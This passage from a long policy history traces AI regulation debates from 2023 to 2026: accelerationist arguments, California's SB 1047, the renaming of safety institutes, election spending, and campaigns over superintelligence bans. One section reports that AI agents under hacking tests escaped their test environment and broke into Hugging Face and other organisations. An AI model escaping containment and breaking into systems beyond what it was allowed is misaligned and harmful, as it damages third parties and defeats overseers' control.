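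Rules on data have had more effect. No company paused because of the pause letter, but nine days after it was published, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites, though the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal. Limits on uses went further, and the EU's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. Such limits were marginal only in the debate about the most capable models.

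There are good reasons for some of this neglect. Breaking up the leading companies might leave more companies racing each other, and a state laboratory could be as careless as a private one. Paying authors doesn't make a model safer. But these are mostly objections to using such measures against loss of control, and they don't apply if the aim is to spread wealth or power. Governments also adopted compute thresholds and welcomed scaling policies despite their known faults.

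A lack of sponsors is also part of the explanation. Donors had paid people to turn thresholds and tests into proposals detailed enough for an official to put into a draft. Public ownership of AI had no comparable support. Yet the head of a federal agency backed antitrust, and publishers with plenty of lawyers backed data rights. One of the richest organisations in the field backed the moratorium but failed to persuade governments. Sponsors seem to help a proposal reach officials, but they don't ensure that anyone adopts it.

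The explanation based on company interests fits the American record best. The federal government adopted reporting duties and voluntary testing, which cost companies little, but not licences, break-ups or a halt, which would have cost them much more. The White House's retreat in May 2026 is the most direct evidence, because those who lobbied have been named. But the explanation is incomplete. Biden could order reports and set up an institute without Congress, while licences needed legislation, and Congress passed very little on any technology in those years. And the EU adopted binding duties for the most capable models even though OpenAI and others had lobbied to weaken the law.

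Workers had the least presence in the debate about advanced AI, but some of them still won binding limits on its use. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers struck for 148 days, partly over AI. Their new contract lets studios use AI but forbids them to require writers to use it, and studios must tell writers when material they give them was AI-generated. The studios couldn't make most of their programmes without the writers, so the writers didn't need a policy institute's paper or a vote in Congress to win these terms.

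## The turn to competition and national security, 2023 to early 2026

The Hollywood writers and the people who signed the extinction statement both wanted limits on AI, though they had little else in common. Marc Andreessen thought the limits were the danger. He had helped create the first popular web browser and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. A week after the extinction statement, Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the alarm a moral panic. He said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. Two years later the American government had adopted much of his position, though not only because of him.

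### The case for speed

That October, Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, set out the positive case for accelerationism. In outline, it runs:

1. Economic growth has three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology.
2. Rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth.
3. Markets are the best way to develop technology, and inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create.
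4. AI can help solve almost any problem, and could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and war.
5. So slowing AI down costs lives, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder".

His best evidence is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle for stopping its spread, and coal smoke has killed many people who could have lived if reactors had replaced coal plants. The victims of such caution are hard to see. The 2% figure, from the economist William Nordhaus, is weaker evidence because it describes how sellers and buyers divide the gains from an invention and leaves out harm to anyone else.

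The last step holds only if a delay would save fewer people than would die because of it. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. If the delay also lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million of the eight billion people now alive, in expectation. Nobody knows how many deaths AI could prevent or how much a delay would lower the chance of extinction. Fortune (2023) made both parts of this objection, asking who wanted to slow AI in medicine and also asking about the lives that AI might end.

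Andreessen avoids the calculation because he thinks the danger is imaginary. AI "doesn't want" anything, he wrote in June, and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. Samuel and Searle had made much the same argument, and his version fails against Bostrom for the same reason theirs did. In margin notes on the essay, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out that this also conflicts with Andreessen's claim, a few pages earlier, that the same software would be an "infinitely compassionate" tutor to every child.

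The manifesto also lists enemies, among them "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "sustainability". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that this list spoiled the rest. Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, objected that an optimist works for a good future instead of declaring it inevitable.

These ideas came from different sources. Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land. Land was quite willing to see machines displace people, but Andreessen insisted that his own version was "pro-human". The first name on Andreessen's list of "patron saints" is the online pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who in 2022 helped start effective accelerationism, a movement named in parody of effective altruism.

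Andreessen did accept two dangers. The first was that criminals and hostile governments would misuse AI, and he recommended using existing laws and defensive AI against them. The second was Chinese dominance, which he called "the single greatest risk of AI" in the final part of the June essay on a16z's site.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, developed the second point in June 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the survival of free countries depends on staying ahead of China. Unlike Andreessen, Aschenbrenner took loss of control seriously. He wanted America to have a large enough lead that it could slow down when the work became most dangerous. His argument is stronger than Andreessen's because it holds even if Bostrom was right about the risk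 of losing control.

Some accelerationists argue that speed reduces the danger. The newsletter article *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, presents it as the solution to AI risk. Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell had worked out when something like this could be true. If the world runs a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year until better technology ends the danger, the total risk is about 10% if that takes 50 years and about 5% if it takes 25. But if the danger lies in switching on the first machine that nobody can control, switching it on sooner doesn't make it safer.

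Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates how much safety rules would cost. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. Testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train a future model. People at AI companies told him the total, including delay and paperwork, was closer to 1% of training costs, and he allows another 1% for later rules. These rules would reduce the American advantage to about 9.8 to one, while selling China advanced chips could reduce it to about two to one.

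Alexander sympathises with the safety movement and his figures are rough, but they make it hard to argue that disclosure rules would lose America the race. They also support Andreessen's side against a pause, because a six-month halt by American companies alone would use up a quarter to a half of a one-to-two-year lead.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the bill that became the main test of these arguments. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train, along with versions modified at a cost of another $10 million. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general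 and be able to turn off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster.

The bill's sponsors came from both sides of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. A press release on the California State Senate site carries statements from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, a group concerned with economic power. Hinton, Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Musk, who owned an AI company, supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the bill would drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should handle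 national security.

Some opponents in venture capital warned that founders could go to prison. The bill would have made it perjury to lie to the state about a safety plan. In August, Wiener replaced that penalty with civil ones, dropped a proposed new agency, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Most of the companies still opposed the bill.

Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that it ignored smaller, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of large ones. These objections are consistent if the risk depends on how people use a model, as the EU had assumed in 2021, even though the first supports covering more models and the second fewer. But a general-purpose model that can help design a weapon is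 dangerous whatever its developer intends it for.

The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

Newsom did not accept Andreessen's account. He wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in his state, but he did not mention China. Concern about local business and doubts about the threshold were enough to stop the bill, and a year later he signed the narrower law on safety frameworks.

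### From safety to security

In July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, and Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump. After the election Trump chose David Sacks, another venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at a16z, joined the White House. The investors had influence before they changed sides. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, listened to Andreessen. The conflict-of-interest objection to Horizon's fellows applies at least as strongly to officials from investment firms.

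Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. This ended the order's reporting requirements, but not the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Three days later, a new order made American dominance in AI the aim of policy and called for an action plan.

On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched leading American ones on many tests and that anyone could download. *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece from Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation, describes a "Sputnik-like panic moment", after which AI companies used the Chinese threat to argue against regulation. R1 made that argument more persuasive, but it doesn't explain the revocation, which Republicans had promised six months earlier.

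The foundation also treats the name of the Paris summit that February, the AI Action Summit, as part of a backlash against talk of extinction. France had chosen the name before Trump won the election. JD Vance, the vice president, made the new American position clear in his speech to the summit. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and he criticised European rules on technology. He added that he was not dismissing all safety concerns, but he suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to.

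Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The remit narrowed to serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. The chair and chief scientist stayed, and the minister, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change. Most of that work continued, including testing models before release and studying loss of control, and that July the institute launched its fund for alignment research.

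The American institute changed more. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that burdened American companies. In September it published a test of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. The centre remained part of the same standards agency and, by agreement with AI companies, still tested whether their models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

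Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names but kept most of the testing that people worried about catastrophe had wanted. Less of the work on bias and misinformation survived, although it had never been central to either institute. A Labour government and a Republican one made similar changes within four months of each other, which suggests that one party's view of the future can't explain them. Britain may have wanted to please Washington, but that is conjecture.

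*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, contained more than 90 measures to remove regulations, build data centres and sell American AI abroad. It proposed that federal agencies consider a state's AI laws when awarding some funds, and that the government remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guidance on AI risk. It also backed research on understanding and controlling AI systems, tests of the most capable models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Much of this could have come from the safety field's own proposals, but the plan presented these measures as ways for America to win, and it proposed no limit on how capable a model could become.

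Competition with China does not explain American chip policy very well. Sacks opposed safety rules partly because of the race with China, but he also favoured selling more American chips abroad, arguing that this would keep other countries dependent on American technology. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which was far better than the chips it had previously been allowed to sell there. People close to effective altruism often favoured stricter export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that one Horizon fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another had worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped write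 the bill, and Horizon said that host offices direct the fellows' work.

### Two studies of the language

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

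They found two styles of security argument. One names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional measures, while the other describes scattered possible harms and calls for prevention, usually through ordinary regulation. A report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, mostly takes the first approach, and Biden's order mostly takes the second. "Militarization" makes up 10.67% of the codes assigned to the commission's report and 1.60% of those assigned to the order, while "regulation" makes up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. Scientists more often described a danger to humanity as a whole, as in the extinction statement.

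The distinction is useful because a measure taken against one country can protect others too. If the US government makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. But fear of a rival can also lead governments to cut corners or, at worst, attack each other's data centres. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore prefer the second style.

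Their texts stop in 2024, so they can't show that the Trump administration changed the style. They call their comparison of Trump's first term with Biden's "inconclusive", and one of Trump's 2020 orders mostly uses the language of risk. The press sample comes only from CNN and the *New York Times*. They don't report checking whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way. The Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks employs both of them and paid for the study, so their preference for managing global risks is not surprising. Counting words also can't establish that an audience accepted a securitizing move.

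*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's from October 2023, and the research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute. Oldenburg and Papyshev examine how each describes the future, the social order, the role of science, and people's power to change the outcome. They conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the recommended remedy. The remedy is a worldwide halt for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and research led by the communities that technology harms for DAIR.

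One text can't show how common a position is. MIRI wants a halt, for example, but many safety researchers want tests or licences, and some work at the companies MIRI wants to stop. DAIR's text is mainly about how to do research, so it is weak evidence of what critics of AI think governments should do. "Fixed unless we act" is also a weak kind of determinism, since a doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation thinks the decision to operate matters. Andreessen's manifesto ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch that the future is "open, not predetermined".

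Oldenburg and Papyshev call the comparison a snapshot and say they haven't explained how such ideas reach policymakers, but they find accelerationist and nationalist language in Trump's January 2025 order. Andreessen's endorsement and the appointment of people from his industry suggest one route, though a president who already disliked regulation may have chosen advisers who agreed with him.

### Election money

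In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opponents of state regulation then turned to elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections but must name its donors. One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

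Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* lists Leading the Future's main backers as a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. OpenAI says that it is staying out of the midterm elections and that the Brockmans are donating personally. Perplexity, an AI company that is barred from such donations because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate legal entity.

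On the other side is Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI safeguards and doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic gave it $20 million on the condition that it not use the money to influence federal elections. The non-profit has passed at least $5.5 million to three super PACs. Given Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors, whose names are secret. A few people gave to the super PACs openly, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 to counter the industry's spending.

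Industry groups hide donors too. Leading the Future funds a non-profit called Build American AI, which Transformer thinks almost certainly has undisclosed donors of its own. Innovation Council Action, which supports Trump's AI policy, doesn't name its donors. But Transformer, itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, found that only Public First Action was passing money from undisclosed donors to super PACs, and criticised it for doing so while demanding transparency from AI companies.

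From the sums above, Leading the Future had about five times Public First Action's known total, and an even larger advantage in federal races. Meta was also preparing to spend $65 million through its own groups, the *New York Times* reported in February 2026. The main opponents of AI rules therefore had more money for elections than the supporters of those rules. The industry was divided, with Anthropic funding the supporters and OpenAI's president funding the opponents.

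### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen borrowed a distinction from economics between Baptists and bootleggers. During Prohibition, Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers profited from the ban. He compared sincere believers in AI risk to the Baptists, and executives who wanted protection from competitors to the bootleggers. He then counted many of the believers as bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks and activist groups employed them, and wrote that they "are paid to be doomers". By this test, an investor whose firm profits when AI companies grow is a bootlegger for the other side. Andreessen conceded that attacking people's motives was not enough.

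In November 2025, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimated that a few donors had spent more than $1 billion. She had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and concluded that the movement came from the top down. Sacks also cited a survey in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

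Open Philanthropy responded that AI had great potential and unprecedented risks, and said it funded nonpartisan work on both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was more fragmented than Weiss-Blatt suggested. He said most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the donors talked about. He also argued that people shouldn't dismiss a risk because rich people believe in it.

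The donations are real, and many of the groups are connected, but the survey figures Sacks cited are poor evidence of the donations' effect. They match an Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025. In that survey, only 40% of Canadians and 36% of Dutch people thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, although the donors he blamed had spent much less in those countries. The American figure had risen four points since 2022, while the donations grew.

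The *New York Times* reported that November that Sacks and his firm still held hundreds of AI-related investments, though his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. Those investments don't refute his charge, just as Moskovitz's grants don't refute a warning about AI. A better test of the charge would be whether Americans who had seen the donors' campaigns distrusted AI more than similar people who hadn't, but Sacks offered no such comparison.

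## The 2026 incidents and the dispute over who raised the alarm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Anthropic then found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and Meta found that one of its models had hacked another company. In these later cases people had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet, so they are weaker evidence that AI models can escape a test environment.

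Nobody died in the incidents, and they came nowhere close to the disasters Bostrom described. But politicians who warned about loss of control could now cite break-ins that the companies themselves had admitted. Before the incidents, they had mostly predictions and laboratory examples, and Sacks could blame the public's alarm on donors.

### From a kill switch to a ban

The first proposals were mild bills that did not aim to slow the companies down. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In the same weeks Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Zvi describes in *AI #179 Part 2* as a national version of the disclosure laws that California and New York had already passed.

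On 28 July, 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. The count comes from The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication that later attacked the letter. Few people at the leading companies had signed the pause letter of 2023. This time, people whose own work would be affected were asking for a slowdown, so opponents could no longer attribute the idea to ignorance of the technology.

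On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. The same day, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams described as a set of voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

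Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' summary of their bill. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would halt all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. A company that broke the ban could face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty", and a person up to 20 years in prison.

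Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Stanford Review reports that the thread had 175 million views and that 27 members of Congress reposted it. Coxon had no new evidence about the break-in, but lawmakers started asking for advice. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get their attention, described a meeting with one representative that grew to about six as others came in. In his account, which Zvi reprints, they asked how much time was left and what they should do.

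Dario Amodei answered on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the government and the American companies to agree on limits to the speed of AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within hours. In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it had objected to stopping alone. A joint slowdown would remove that objection. No company would have to slow down before the others, so a chief executive could support the proposal without committing to immediate action.

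Andrea Miotti, who runs the British campaign group ControlAI, thought Amodei had asked for far too little. Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. In 2023 no leading company had agreed to a six-month pause, but by mid-September 2026 a slowdown had become the moderate option, between a ban and Trump's policy.

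Government policy changed less than the debate did. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on the day Coxon resigned. It would ban any AI system that can seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective, and let ministers restrict the "precursors" of such systems. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that his government called it the wrong approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* lists the bill's second reading for 13 November and describes the bill as unlikely to go much further, because bills without government support rarely do.

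Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that America would "only encourage superintelligence". He also said official documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he seemed unaware that the word already had a narrower meaning. The next day, Sanders and Casar formally introduced their bill to make superintelligence, in that narrower sense, a crime.

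On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. Each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody could enforce any of this in court. By signing, Trump went further than he had earlier in the month and accepted that outsiders should check the companies. The checks took the form that the companies had preferred since 2023.

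The change was larger among Democrats. Gavin Newsom, who vetoed California's safety bill in 2024, signed an order in September to speed up independent oversight of AI companies, and the governor of Maryland published a plan to regulate them. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* connects both to the 2028 presidential race. Some Republicans shifted too. An observer quoted by Zvi said that a senator at a Senate hearing on rogue AI asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself. The observer thought every senator present wanted new legislation and stricter liability, but he was sympathetic to the witnesses and was describing only one subcommittee.

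### Who wrote the two bills

The blogger Sayer Ji wrote on 14 September that ControlAI had drafted Sanders's bill in London and that its only publicly named funder was Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round. On this account, Sanders was serving a billionaire's interests after decades of attacking billionaires. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) repeated the claim about the bill's origin the same day. Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026) put it in a headline the next day, but the article itself said that key elements of the proposal reportedly came from London and that ControlAI had consulted on the bill.

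Ji was less careful than his sources. Ji (2026) quotes *TIME*, which reported that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one", and *Wired*, which reported that ControlAI's American division had "provided input" on the U.S. bill. He corrected his headline accordingly on 9 November, after the original version had been in circulation for eight weeks.

ControlAI was open about its part in the British bill. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) recorded that ControlAI published the text and named itself as the drafter the day before Sobel introduced it. Sobel also thanked ControlAI in the House of Commons. Ji has a stronger case about the American bill, because Sanders's announcement named no outside adviser. Voters have as much reason to want to know about any outside advisers as they had to want to know about the fellows whom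 Open Philanthropy's money placed in Congress. ControlAI also publishes no list of its funders, and nobody has reported how much Tallinn gave.

The bills' contents give some further evidence about who wrote what. Both would ban superintelligence at home and then seek a treaty, but they define superintelligence differently, and only the American bill would halt the rest of advanced AI development. Miotti writes that ControlAI had been showing its own draft to congressional offices of both parties, and that this draft would let other AI development continue. So the general halt, which would hurt the companies soonest, probably did not come from ControlAI. Sanders was already promoting a pause on new data centres in June, according to Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026).

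Ji argues that Anthropic would gain from the bill. According to an early summary, the bill would cover any system that someone could easily modify to make it superintelligent. Outsiders can modify open models but not Anthropic's, so this might well put open models at a disadvantage. But the bill would also stop Anthropic from developing more advanced models until a new department existed and had written its rules, which makes it an unlikely way for an investor to help the company.

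Townhall is also wrong to complain that the ban could cover old software that beats people at narrow tasks. Both published summaries require performance across many domains, so a chess program would not qualify.

### Was the campaign coordinated?

The Stanford Review made the broader charge that effective altruists had mounted a "premeditated effort" to use the break-in, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. It does not claim that anyone staged the break-in, so any premeditation must lie in what came afterwards, and the best available way to test the charge is to examine the order of events.

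ControlAI had prepared much of its British campaign before July. Over 100 parliamentarians had joined its call for binding rules by December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. In *UK ASI Draft Bill*, online by late May, ControlAI announced that it had drafted a British ban with a parliamentary lawyer and that supportive lawmakers would soon introduce it. By early June, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it was working with Sobel on an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. In June 2026 Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who advises ControlAI, set out the sequence of a British ban followed by an international one in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank.

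A British bill was therefore probably coming whether or not OpenAI lost control of anything, but it isn't clear that the American one was. Sanders had worried about loss of control before the summer, and Casar had picked up the idea from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but Sanders's office gave the break-ins as the reason for the bill. The incidents also brought in people whom the campaigners had failed to recruit, including most of the employees who signed the letter and the heads of the companies. Preparation explains why finished proposals were available within weeks much better than it explains why so many people suddenly wanted them.

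The Review's other evidence consists of connections. Two organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped with the employees' letter, which acknowledged their support. The Review links Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through past jobs, political donations and an account on the Effective Altruism Forum. It does the same for METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in, and also cites a marriage and some former romantic relationships. Most of these connections seem to be real, but a forum account is poor evidence of what somebody was planning in July. The field is also small, and the same few donors have funded much of it, so almost any group qualified to investigate rogue agents would have similar ties.

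Some of the details are wrong or tell only half the story:

- The Review credits Tallinn with founding and leading the Future of Life Institute. He was one of several founders, and Max Tegmark has been its president.
- It finds it significant that Anthropic ranks first among the contributors to Obernolte's campaign. Companies can't give directly to federal candidates, so such rankings add up gifts from employees and political committees. Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes Anthropic's side, supported Obernolte as well, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.
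- It calls the break-in "a standalone cybersecurity incident", although Anthropic and Meta had reported others.

The Review's best evidence concerns Coxon. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes, including that of Encode's general counsel. Someone had clearly planned the publicity. But people who resign in protest often give a newspaper the story in advance, and this evidence shows only that Coxon had help with an announcement. The Review prints no messages, drafts or payment records showing that the organisations arranged the sequence of events, which it would need to establish that a campaign ran from July to September.

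Coxon also accused Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that the whole affair was for Anthropic's benefit. It's still possible, since he spoke well of agreements between companies to slow down, and Amodei proposed one four days later. Going by the dates, Amodei may have planned his essay long before, written it because of Coxon, or seen that it would now get a hearing.

*The Eight-Year Influence Operation* (Ji 2026) concedes that "none of this requires anyone to have secretly coordinated with anyone". Its remaining complaint is that campaigners and sponsors disclosed too little. That complaint is fair, and it also applies to the people who paid for the other side's campaigns.

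### Effective altruism as a political target

Academics, bloggers and a few reporters had written the histories of who funded AI safety. Sacks turned one into a political argument in 2025, when he used Weiss-Blatt's total to attack a "Doomer Industrial Complex". By June 2026, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* was attacking Humans First as a front for effective altruists. The group had recruited conservatives such as Steve Bannon. The argument about funding, like ControlAI's bill, therefore existed before the break-in.

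In September government departments began to use it. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post from the Department of War (the Pentagon): "Americanism, not effective altruism." Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", but he used that phrase in February, during a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military's use of its models. A White House memo accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to their interest in animal welfare.

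It is well documented that many people in AI safety belong to this movement or take its money. The officials inferred from this that the movement invented the danger. Forlini in turn infers that the officials attacked effective altruism to discredit the worry before it led to legislation. The timing and the administration's opposition to regulation are consistent with this, but none of the quoted officials gave that as their reason.

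Critics of the industry have tried to show that money lies behind the backlash as well. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. In January 2026, he wrote in the online publication Model Republic about a burst of posts against a bill to keep advanced chips from China. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers. Similar wording is good evidence of a common source, but it doesn't establish what that source was or that anybody paid, and the headline presents payment as a question.

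In March Innovation Council Action announced that it would spend $100 million promoting Trump's AI policy, and Sacks welcomed it. But by June, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* could point only to a defunct political committee and an unsuccessful YouTube video. Announced sums are as unreliable here as they were with the donors to AI safety. Both articles came out months before the September attacks on effective altruism, so they can't show who, if anyone, organised them. The sponsors of Leading the Future are on public record, but their opposition to AI rules isn't evidence that they wrote the Pentagon's posts.

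The movement's organisations replied mostly by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026). He denied that effective altruism is the same as AI safety, and said that global health had received much more of its money for many years. In the same report, Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can welcomed the movement's lack of a leader or spokesperson, but admitted that its story sometimes goes untold as a result.

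Robinson's point about money is a fairly good answer to the White House memo. It is a weaker answer to Sacks, because a movement can spend most of its money on malaria and still be the main funder of AI safety. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at one of the movement's conferences, came closer to accepting the critics' history but drew the opposite conclusion. He said that without those pioneers, nobody would take the danger seriously today.

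### What voters said, and what they did

Polls that autumn found that the public was worried about AI, but also about many other things. The published reports of these polls don't include sample sizes.

| Question, as reported | Who and when | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is there that AI will destroy humanity? | Americans, in a *Politico* poll reported on 23 September | 63% at least a moderate risk |
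| How likely is it that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival? | Voters, in September polling by David Shor | 64% very or somewhat likely |
| Where does AI rank among issues by importance? | Voters, in the same polling | 22nd of 39 |
| Will AI do society more harm or more good? | Voters, in NBC's exit poll on 3 November | Two-thirds more harm |
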